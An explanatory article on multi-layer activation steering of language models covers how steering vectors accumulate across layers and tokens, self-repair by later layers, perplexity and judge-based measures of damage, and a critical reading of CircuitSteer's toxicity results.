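# Steering many layers of a language model at once: why the output can change unexpectedly, and how to prevent it

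## Steering a language model at one layer or several

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, a program adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. A suitable vector makes the text more cheerful, for example, or less flattering to the user. Researchers often make this change at a single layer. Multi-layer steering makes it at two or more layers in the same pass, and its results are harder to predict because each change alters the input to every later layer. The combined effect can be much larger than the researcher wanted, or of a different kind. In extreme cases, the model repeats phrases or produces nonsense. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

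### The residual stream and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token over and over. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers: 26 in Gemma-2-2B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, two models that recur in this literature. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, write what a layer does to it as

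h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and F is that layer's computation, which has an attention part that brings in information from other tokens and an MLP part that works on each token separately. F differs from layer to layer. The plus sign matters most for steering, because it means that each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it. For this reason, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory. Anything added at layer 5 is still in the stream at layer 25, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

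Steering uses the same operation. At a chosen layer, h(l) becomes

h(l) + a·v(l)

where v(l) is the steering vector and a is the steering strength. A negative strength makes the behaviour less likely. The layers above process the altered stream as they would any other. *Implementing activation steering*, an introduction for beginners on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest recipe for a vector: run the model on the word "Love", run it on "Hate", and subtract the second activation from the first. Adding the result while the model reads "I hate the world" moves the internal representation towards "I love the world".

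The difference in activations between one pair of words reflects much that is specific to those words, so most researchers average over many examples. They usually use the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed this difference from multiple-choice questions. They ended each question once with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and recorded the activations at that letter. Because the two prompts differ in only one token, subtraction cancels most of what they share. They then added the averaged difference to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

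With a residual stream of three numbers and two pairs of examples, the calculation looks like this:

| | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, −2, 1) |
| Average | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, −1, 0). The third number went down in one pair and up in the other, so the changes average to zero. Adding the vector at strength 0.5 changes a residual stream of (1, 1, 1) to (2, 0.5, 1).

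Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream and often a recognisable meaning. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes boosting a feature for culinary terms while asking models how to organise a closet, which led smaller models to write about food.

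### Four ways to intervene at several layers

The simplest method is to compute one vector and add it at every chosen layer. This assumes that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer, which is doubtful. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that a direction rotates across the layers it studies, so it computes projections separately for each layer.

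Many researchers therefore give each layer its own vector. For example, the code for *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a paper on emotion in a speech model, scales each layer's vector to length one, then multiplies it by the median length of the residual stream at that layer. This keeps a given strength comparable across layers, whereas a vector of fixed length would have a much larger effect where the stream is short than where it is long. The code also multiplies each vector by a factor that falls linearly from 1 at layer 0 to 0 at layer 31, so later layers are steered less strongly. The default strength is 0.30.

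Vectors for the same behaviour at different layers may have little in common. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained vectors for reasoning tasks, the shift an early vector caused at later layers was nearly at right angles to those layers' own vectors. Another problem is that the common protocol computes all the vectors on the unsteered model and then applies them together. *TopoSteer* (2026) points out that measurements from the unsteered model may no longer describe it once the first vector is applied.

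A researcher can also steer different behaviours at different layers, for example politeness at layer 10 and refusal at layer 20. The methods used to compute these vectors don't ensure that they are compatible. Saadatinia and colleagues warn that even vectors for a single behaviour can work against one another when they are computed independently at each layer.

The remaining arrangement removes a direction from the residual stream, often at every layer, so that the model cannot use the information that direction carries.

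### Why addition accumulates and removal does not

*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential treatment, sets the two operations side by side. Addition is the formula above. Removal is a projection:

h becomes h − (h·v / |v|²) v

The dot product h·v multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and sums the results. It measures how much of v the stream contains. |v|² is the squared length of v. For the earlier example of the stream (1, 1, 1) and the vector (2, −1, 0), the dot product is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and the squared length is 5, so removal subtracts one fifth of the vector and leaves (0.6, 1.2, 1). The dot product of that result with the vector is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so a second removal changes nothing. *LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing a concept from activations, uses a more refined projection, and applying it twice also gives the same result as applying it once.

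A layer between two removals may add some of the direction back. The second removal then takes out only what that layer added.

Addition has no such limit. Two additions at strength 0.5 take (1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 1), and ten take it to (11, −4, 1), if the layers in between contribute nothing. Real layers respond to the change, so the true total is not this sum. But the amount added at each step doesn't depend on the stream's current value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the major limitations of CAA, because the method adds the same amount whether or not the model was already showing the behaviour.

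Removing a concept can still damage the model if it takes out too much the first time. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, deletes directions in repeated rounds until a classifier can no longer find the concept. When *LEACE* tested it by erasing parts of speech from the language model BERT, twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, while the paper's own method removed 17. *LEACE* argues that this extra damage makes the older method unusable at several layers, because the output becomes gibberish. Even the more careful method does harm when the model relies on the erased information. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

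### Why steer more than one layer

Steering at a single layer seems safer if the changes added at each layer accumulate. But later layers may undo a change made at only one layer, which is a reason to steer at several. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented similar behavior when researchers disabled one attention layer and another layer compensated. That experiment removed a layer's contribution, whereas steering adds to the model's activations, so the finding may not apply to steering.

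*Stories in Space* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Researchers steered how strongly Llama-3.1-8B judged concepts such as sadness to apply to a short story. They first used the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. Steering with these vectors at one layer had no useful effect because later layers corrected for it, but steering across a span of seven layers worked. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports a similar correction in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it token by token. Those models corrected most of a change made at layer 6 before the final layers, though extreme changes had a lasting effect.

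However, this correction does not always happen. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering at one layer turned the last token's vector by about 12 degrees at that layer, and the angle grew to over 40 degrees by the final layer. The change therefore did not simply fade, though the angle is little evidence of whether the intended behaviour got stronger. In *Stories in Space*, difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer in the same model where probe weights had failed. The kind of vector seems to matter as much as the number of layers, probably because later layers don't necessarily use a direction that is good for detecting a concept.

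A model can also recover from steering in the text it writes. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, when steered towards an irrelevant topic, sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. It did this successfully in 3.8% of responses, and the smaller models did in under 1%. This recovery happens over the course of an answer, unlike the cancelling described above, which happens between layers within one forward pass.

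Steering a single layer barely changes some behaviours. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tried to stop models from abandoning a right answer when a user challenges it. In Qwen3-8B, steering at best reduced this from 4.8% to 3.2% of cases, and in OLMo-2 7B the steering vector did no better than a random one. Steering Qwen3-4B at layer 18 stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but it also eliminated nearly all the cases in which the model rightly corrected a wrong answer. The same steering at layers 24 and 28 had no effect. For tutoring behaviours, *PIVOT* (2026) found that steering twelve layers worked better than steering one at a comparable total magnitude.

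If steering at one layer has only a weak effect, steering at more layers may not help, because the vector itself may be the problem. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that CAA is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Steering along straight lines at more layers would not obviously fix this.

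Saadatinia and colleagues argue more generally that concepts form gradually over many layers, so a change at one layer affects only part of the computation. Repeated changes in compatible directions keep the residual stream from drifting back to its unsteered course. But preventing that drift also keeps the model from recovering from a bad change.

### Measures of damage

A steered model's output can stop being toxic only because the model no longer writes proper sentences, so researchers measure the quality of the text as well as the behaviour they are trying to change. Coherence here means that the text is fluent, stays on the subject and answers the prompt, and no single metric measures all three.

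Perplexity is the most common measure. A language model assigns a probability to each token in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Normalised perplexity is the perplexity of steered text divided by that of unsteered text, so 1 means no change. Saadatinia and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on harmless prompts and found a median perplexity of 27.5 without steering, 30.4 with their method (a ratio of about 1.1) and 46.0 with one single-layer CAA setting (about 1.7).

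High perplexity suggests incoherent text, but low perplexity can be a sign of repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. If a model repeats one word without end, each new token has a probability near 1 and the perplexity falls to nearly 1, its lowest possible value. The ratio to a baseline perplexity of 27.5 would then be about 0.04, which would look like a large improvement if lower were always better. Strong steering tends to cause such repetition. McKenzie and colleagues saw answers degrade into it at high strengths, even with a penalty on repeated words.

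Saadatinia and colleagues guard against this by accepting only normalised perplexities between 0.01 and 1.5, limits they set with a model judge and then by reading the outputs. The lower limit is lax because perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity can drop below 0.01 only if the unsteered perplexity is above 100. With an unsteered perplexity of 27.5, a single word repeated forever would pass. Some of the results they accept are as low as 0.12, about an eighth of the unsteered perplexity. Such text may be fluent and merely plain, but the ratio alone is not enough to tell.

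Researchers therefore use a second measure, a fluency score from a judge, which is another language model instructed to grade the output. Saadatinia and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score toxicity and fluency together, and found that CAA reduced toxicity most only where fluency dropped sharply. The judges also need checking. McKenzie and colleagues compared theirs with four other models and reached the same conclusions with each, though different models may make the same mistakes. *Line of Sight* (2025), which steered models that take images as well as text, compared its judge with people and found close agreement on coherence.

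The third measure is accuracy on standard benchmarks, which shows whether steering has harmed abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of multi-step school mathematics problems. Panickssery and colleagues sampled ten questions from each MMLU subject and saw no significant effect from CAA. Under strong multi-layer steering with the *CircuitSteer* method, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.672 to 0.641 on MMLU and from 0.824 to 0.800 on GSM8K. A good MMLU score is weak evidence about long answers, because each question needs only one letter, and a model that chooses the right letter can still start repeating itself a few sentences into free text.

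## How changes at successive layers add up

A difference-in-means vector contains everything that separates two kinds of example at one layer, including what the layers below have already contributed. Adding such vectors at several consecutive layers therefore adds the earlier contributions to the residual stream more than once. For small changes, the size of the excess can be calculated in a few lines of algebra.

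### The natural difference between two kinds of example

Let d(l) be the difference in means for the residual stream entering layer l. We call this the natural difference because it comes from the text alone, with no steering. CAA adds d(l) at layer l when the strength is 1.

A small change in the stream entering layer l changes the stream leaving it. The Jacobian J(l) is a table of slopes, each giving the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. In Llama-3.1-8B, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. Multiplying J(l) by a small input change gives the approximate output change. Because the layer adds the result of its own computation, F, to the stream, J(l) is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F. The identity matrix copies the input change, and the Jacobian of F gives F's approximate response to it.

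To first order, the natural difference at the next layer is then

d(l+1) = J(l)·d(l) + u(l)

The first term is the difference that layer l receives from earlier layers and passes on. The second, u(l), is the part of the difference that is new at layer l. Much of it comes from other tokens, because attention takes information about the words that distinguish the two sets of examples and adds it to the current token's stream. The rest of u(l) is approximation error, which grows with the size of the change.

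Now suppose a researcher runs the model on an ordinary prompt and adds d(l) at every layer, starting at layer 1. Let e(l) be the steered stream minus the unsteered stream, just after the addition at layer l. Then e(1) = d(1), and if the Jacobians are about the same on this prompt as on the examples,

e(l+1) = J(l)·e(l) + d(l+1)

When u(l) is zero, the layers only pass on what they receive. Layer 1 turns d(1) into d(2), and the researcher then adds another d(2), making 2·d(2). Layer 2 turns that into 2·d(3), and the next addition makes it 3·d(3). After k additions the total is k·d(k), or k times the natural difference. This holds whether the layers copy, stretch, shrink or rotate the vector, because they treat the added part the same way as the natural one. At strength a the total is k·a times the natural difference, so a strength of 0.3, which looks cautious, adds up to three times the natural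 difference over ten layers.

### When each layer contributes something new

The multiple is smaller if the layers add something of their own. In the following example, the stream is a single number, every layer copies its input (J = 1), and each layer after the first adds 0.25 (u = 0.25).

| Layer | Natural difference | New at this layer | Steering adds | Total after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
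| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 5.5 |

The total is 5.5, about 3.1 times the natural value of 1.75, because the first layer's contribution of 1 is counted four times and the three later contributions of 0.25 are counted three times, twice and once, respectively.

If every layer, including the first, contributed the same amount, the total after k layers would be (k+1)/2 times the natural difference, or 5.5 times for ten layers and 16.5 times for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The multiple is close to 1 only if nearly all of the difference arises at the last layers steered.

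The example assumes that steering does not recreate u(l), because attention took u(l) from words that an ordinary prompt lacks. But if the researcher steers every token, attention also reads shifted streams at the other positions, and the total can exceed 5.5. This happens because all the vectors come from the unsteered model, a practice that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also criticises. Sequential estimation, explained in a later section, corrects for the excess.

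### One vector at many layers

Adding the same vector at every chosen layer avoids repeated counting in the sense above, but the additions still accumulate, at a rate that depends on what the layers do to them. Let g be the gain, the factor by which one layer changes the vector's length. If the vector has length 1 and keeps its direction, the total after k additions is

1 + g + g² + … + g^(k−1)

| Effect of each layer | 10 layers | 20 layers | 30 layers |
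|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the vector by 10% | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Copies it | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Amplifies it by 10% | 15.9 | 57.3 | 164.5 |

With a gain of 0.9, the total stays below 10 no matter how many layers the researcher steers, but with a gain of 1.1 it grows without limit. The total with the higher gain is about 2.4 times as large after ten layers and 17 times as large after thirty, so a small error in the estimated gain becomes a large error in the predicted effect.

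### What each layer contributes in a real model

How closely real models follow this pattern depends on how much of the difference each layer carries over from earlier layers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this in *Steer Like the LLM* for differences that a prompt produces. They used instructions to bring out an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then compared the activations for the same response with and without the instruction.

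Their accumulated effect at layer l is the total difference between the two runs, which corresponds to d(l). To measure the local effect, they fed the stream from the instructed run into layer l but replaced the instruction's own tokens with activations from an uninstructed run. The resulting change in the layer's output is the instruction's direct effect on that layer, which corresponds to attention's share of u(l).

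Both effects are larger in absolute terms in later layers, but the new contributions vary from layer to layer. Some layers take almost nothing from the instruction except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternate with more active ones. The accumulated effect begins to level off around the last layer with a large local effect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trait, the layer chosen for single-layer steering in earlier research was either that layer or the next one.

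Much of the network is close to the u = 0 case. Where a layer reads nothing new, its natural difference is nearly all inherited from earlier layers, so adding it there repeats what the stream already contains. After the levelling-off, each further layer should add roughly another full copy. However, the measurements cover only magnitude, so they don't show how closely the copies match in direction.

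Steering many layers does not have to cause this kind of accumulation. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors for all layers together, so training could adjust each vector to what the others passed on. On Llama-3.2-3B, with coherence matched to that of prompting, a vector trained at one layer scored 57.4 out of 100 for the trait, the jointly trained set scored 95.8, and prompting scored 91.5.

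### Gain and direction

A real Jacobian stretches some directions, shrinks others and rotates most of them, so it has no single gain. When a change passes through several layers, the product of their Jacobians relates the change at the source layer to the change at a later target layer.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand look for the source directions with the greatest gain in this product. They apply the table repeatedly to trial vectors, without ever writing it out, and the vectors turn towards the most amplified directions. This takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. They call the method Power Steering, after power iteration, the standard name for this procedure. On Qwen3-14B, they compared it with CAA and with MELBO, which searches for influential vectors without the linear approximation and needs more computation. They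 used seven Anthropic evaluations of risky tendencies in advanced AI.

Both layer-to-layer methods steered more strongly than CAA. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on the model's preference at the first token of its answer, but fell modestly behind on sampled answers. So the linear account seems to capture most of a vector's effect on the next token, and somewhat less of its effect on a whole answer. These results provide little evidence about the gain of an ordinary steering vector, because the directions these two methods find have the most extreme gain in the model.

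The size of the total change depends as much on the vectors' directions as on gain. Ten vectors of length 1 add up to a length of 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are all at right angles to each other. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that the shift from an early vector is nearly at right angles to the trained vectors at later layers. Those vectors were trained with reinforcement learning, so the finding does not show that accumulation is weak for natural differences, which contain the inherited shift by construction.

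In the same experiments, the shifts also converged by the time they reached the output. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Math-7B one layer at a time and compared the average shifts at the final layer. The last layer's own vector produced a quite different shift, but every pair of the others had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). If ten such shifts had equal length and simply added up, their total would be at least 8.8 times as long as one shift, close to the maximum of 10. Vectors that look unrelated at the layers where they are added can therefore reinforce one another at the output.

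### Where a change affects later layers

The linear estimate is probably safer in the later layers of a model than in the earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. These contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though the layers in the second half mattered just as much for the output.

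So layers in the second half seem to work fairly independently, which is close to the copying case. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) cites research with a similar finding that, in deep models of the usual design, the Jacobians of the later layers approach the identity matrix, which copies its input exactly.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same measure in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a study centred on Qwen3-8B, and found that removing middle layers caused the largest disturbances. The two results differ on how much the earliest layers matter, but both show that the last layers have little influence on computation in the layers after them.

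On this evidence, vectors added in late layers should combine almost as a sum, while vectors added in early or middle layers should also change what many later layers compute. The evidence comes from skipping layers, which is a cruder change than steering because it removes a layer's entire output. It therefore indicates where interactions are likely but not how large they are.

### Testing layers one at a time

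Researchers saw these joint effects before multi-layer steering was common, while trying to find where models store facts. In activation patching, they run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run a corrupted version of the prompt, replace some of the new activations with the saved ones, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

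Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of measuring the effect of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. They restored layers one at a time and summed the effects, and they restored a window of adjacent layers together in one pass. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects.

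Repeated counting cannot explain this excess, because patching replaces each output with its saved value, so no change is counted twice. Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible causes. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from flowing between the layers inside it, or several layers may together produce a boost that none can produce alone. Part of the excess could also come from the measure, since these figures are for the probability of the right answer. When that probability is low, each additional push of the same size raises it by more than the last. But the joint effect was typically at least 20% above the sum across all the combinations of window size, measure and corruption method they tested, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

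A researcher who steers one layer at a time and adds up the effects may therefore underestimate the joint effect, even after correcting for repeated counting. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches windows of two and four layers in models that read bar charts, and similarly warns that the joint result is neither the sum nor the average of the single-layer effects.

### A longer residual stream dilutes a fixed vector

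The growth of the residual stream works against accumulation. Every layer adds to the stream, so its norm tends to grow with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Heimersheim and Turner with observing in 2023 that this growth is exponential in several models. The amount varies considerably between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed.

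Csordás and colleagues explain why the contributions of later layers don't grow in step with the stream. The attention and MLP parts of a layer read a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard length, so at the start of training their outputs are equally large at every depth, while the stream gets longer from layer to layer. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but it usually includes a penalty on large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers.

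The normalisation is also why a fixed vector has less effect on a longer stream. A vector that was 10% as long as the stream is only 2.3% as long once the stream has grown 4.4-fold.

In Gemma-2-2B, *Intrinsic Structure* found that the stream's length grows by about 7.7% per layer. At that rate, the stream is 1.95 times as long at the tenth steered layer as at the first. Ten copies of a fixed vector then add up to about 5.1 times the relative change that one copy made at the first layer, roughly half the tenfold change they would make if the stream did not grow.

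Dilution gives much less protection when the vectors are natural differences. These differences also tend to grow with depth, as the prompt effects in *Steer Like the LLM* did, so a vector taken from each layer already has a size suited to the stream there. The result that k layers give k times the natural difference does not depend on the stream's length. Researchers who rescale each vector to the length of the stream, as in the speech-model code described earlier, deliberately remove the dilution too.

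### Later components partly cancel a change

Later layers can also counteract a change. Csordás and colleagues found that, after an initial stretch, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tended to write in the opposite direction to what the residual stream already held, while layers in the second half tended to strengthen it. They measured the stream as a whole, so a particular steering vector may be affected differently.

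*The Hydra Effect* showed that later layers can compensate for a disabled attention layer, which is a form of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. It found compensation in many later layers and in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy. It traced part of the compensation to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written.

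In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose an explanation that fits the linear account well. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied this signal in steps rather than deleting it, going from its normal value (+1) through a neutral value (0) to the value it takes for the opposite answer (−1), and on to −7. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict.

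Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably and almost linearly between +1 and −1. Of these, 52 pushed against the signal and 16 pushed with it, but that ratio reflects the selection of components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. The opposing components already push against the signal in the undisturbed model. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair to someone who has just deleted a neuron.

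On this view, compensation is part of J. It operates even when nothing has gone wrong, and within the normal range it removes about the same fraction of a small change as of a moderate one. It lowers the gain along some directions, so those directions belong in the first row of the table of gains above.

The protection probably weakens against large disturbances. Past −1, the response of the later components levelled off and no longer grew in proportion to the disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues liken these doses to steering at a strength above 1. Repeated counting reaches that range quickly. In the four-layer example, a strength of 1 at each layer already gave 3.1 times the natural difference. Ahmad and colleagues also found that in the models with two signal-carrying neurons, disturbing both at a low dose moved the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. When they disturbed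 only one, the other still carried part of the signal. These findings concern individual neurons in one task, while steering shifts the entire stream, so applying them to steering is an inference.

Heyman and Vandeputte observed a partial recovery under actual steering. They added a constant vector at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B and compared the activations with those that an instruction produces. At the steered layer, the steered activations were further from the instructed ones than unsteered activations were, but in later layers they were closer. The later layers therefore turned the change into something more like the natural effect of an instruction, rather than just cancelling it, at least at the strengths in that comparison. The linear account cannot explain what happens when a change is too large for the later layers to do this, which the section on breakdown covers.

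### Accumulation through the generated text

The effects of steering add up across layers within one forward pass, and they also accumulate from token to token. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that steering at successive positions lets the change influence predictions throughout a response. The steered model may choose different words, which then become part of the context for later predictions. Even when the words are the same, attention at later tokens uses the altered activations of earlier ones.

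*Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows that changing only the first word of an answer can affect the whole solution. A steering vector at the last layer has no later layers to act on, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any steering, raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from steering.

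In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect and mostly made "Step" more likely. When the model always picked the most likely token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector. This is plausibly because the vector is still applied after the first word and disturbs the later steps.

The layer-skipping experiments indicate which layers affect later tokens through attention. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and found that skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few layers at the very top. Zhang and colleagues skipped layers only while the model read the prompt and found that changes in the middle layers carried over into the answer. Steering the middle layers can therefore influence later tokens both through attention and through the words the model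 produces, while steering the late layers probably works mostly through the words.

Shifts add up across tokens much as they do across layers. Suppose steering alone shifts each token by s, and a fraction r of the total shift at one token carries over to the next. The shift then approaches s/(1−r), which is twice s for r = 0.5 and ten times s for r = 0.9. If r reaches 1, the shift keeps growing as long as the model writes. These values of r are illustrative, and the carry-over can also be negative, as when Llama-3.3-70B broke off a steered digression and returned to the question. But an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, while most models have a few dozen layers, so even a weak carry-over has more steps in which to build up.

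A constant vector makes this worse in one respect, because it adds the same amount to every token, including the many where an instruction would naturally have almost no effect. Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction's effect is concentrated on certain tokens, such as those that mark sentence boundaries and those where the answer could go either way.

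## What happens as more layers are steered

If changes accumulate as described above, steering more layers at the same strength should do more damage. Saadatinia and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by going from one steered layer to four. With CAA, perplexity rose steeply in Gemma-2-2B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. With their own method, CircuitSteer, it stayed low in both. They conclude that extra layers are harmful only when the vectors at different layers point in incompatible directions. But CAA probably also added much more to the residual stream in total, which could explain much of the result.

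### How CircuitSteer builds its vectors

The method uses existing SAEs for four layers of Gemma-2-2B (6, 12, 18 and 24) and five layers of Llama-3.1-8B (3, 8, 16, 24 and 29). Saadatinia and colleagues run the model on two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless web text, and look for links between features at successive layers in these lists. For example, features at layers 6 and 12 are linked on a given prompt if both are active above a threshold and the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.10.

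The rule is loose, since it accepts directions up to 84 degrees apart. But two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, positive or negative, so the rule still excludes most unrelated pairs.

The researchers then compare how often each link occurs in the two sets. A link that occurs on 40% of the toxic prompts and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.30. They discard links that score 0.05 or less and keep the 30 highest-scoring of the rest. A layer's steering vector is the average direction of its features that belong to any of these links. The researchers add the vectors at all the layers in the same pass with a single strength, which is negative to reduce toxicity.

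Steering vectors at different layers must point in similar directions to avoid interfering with each other. If the vector at layer 12 points partly against the one at layer 6, the two partly cancel, and the model gets two disturbances but little of the intended effect.

### From one layer to four

In the toxicity test, the models continued web text that tends to lead to toxic language, and a classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The effect of steering is the drop in the average of these probabilities. Saadatinia and colleagues applied CAA and CircuitSteer at the same layers, always at strength −3.

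| Layers steered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, CAA: drop in toxicity | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CAA: normalised perplexity | 1.31 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 6.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CircuitSteer: drop in toxicity | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CircuitSteer: normalised perplexity | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAA: drop in toxicity | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
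| Llama-3.1-8B, CAA: normalised perplexity | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CircuitSteer: drop in toxicity | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CircuitSteer: normalised perplexity | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On Gemma, CAA already exceeded the accepted limit of 1.5 with two layers steered, and its perplexity was nearly five times as high with four layers as with one. The additional layers did not reduce toxicity further. CircuitSteer's effect doubled from one to four layers, while its perplexity stayed slightly below that of unsteered text.

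On Llama, CAA's perplexity moved towards the unsteered value as layers were added, without the collapse seen on Gemma. CircuitSteer's perplexity was a tenth of the unsteered value or less, which could mean that the steered text was repetitive or that the unsteered text was unusually messy. In one example in the paper, a judge gave Llama's unsteered text 0.72 out of 2 for fluency and the steered text 1.85. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows why perplexity is hard to interpret here.

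The increases in CircuitSteer's effect are also uncertain. The drop in toxicity had a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.20 on Gemma and 0.17 on Llama. If the sweep used 50 toxic prompts, like the main tests, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.03 on Gemma and 0.02 on Llama. Llama's total increase of 0.017 is smaller than its standard error. Gemma's increase of 0.046 is larger, but the paper reports drops of 0.075, 0.086 and 0.229 for CircuitSteer on Gemma at strength −3 in three experiments, so the numbers seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

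### Why equal strength was probably not an equal dose

CAA reduced toxicity by 0.101 at every number of layers, probably because toxicity had already fallen as low as the classifier's score can go. On harmless prompts, Gemma's average toxicity was 0.0092 without steering and exactly 0.0006 with CircuitSteer and with two different CAA settings. The classifier apparently gives about 0.0006 to any text without toxic content, including nonsense. If the unsteered average in the layer sweep was about 0.102, which the paper doesn't report, then 0.101 was the largest drop possible. CAA would have reached it with one layer, and steering more layers could only have done more damage to the output.

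The vectors probably also had different lengths. SAE directions usually have length 1, and averaging several of them gives a shorter vector unless they all point the same way. In one Gemma experiment with 30 links, CircuitSteer used 33 features over four layers, or about eight per layer. The average of eight such directions at right angles has length 0.35, so a strength of 3 would add a vector of length about 1. A CAA vector keeps the length of the difference in means, which varies by model and layer. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the CAA vectors to match.

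The results also suggest that CAA had the larger dose, since it reduced toxicity more with one layer than CircuitSteer did with four. A fairer comparison in the table would therefore be between CAA at one layer (a toxicity drop of 0.101 at a perplexity ratio of 1.31) and CircuitSteer at four (0.086 at 0.92). CircuitSteer still looks gentler, but by far less than when both methods steer four layers.

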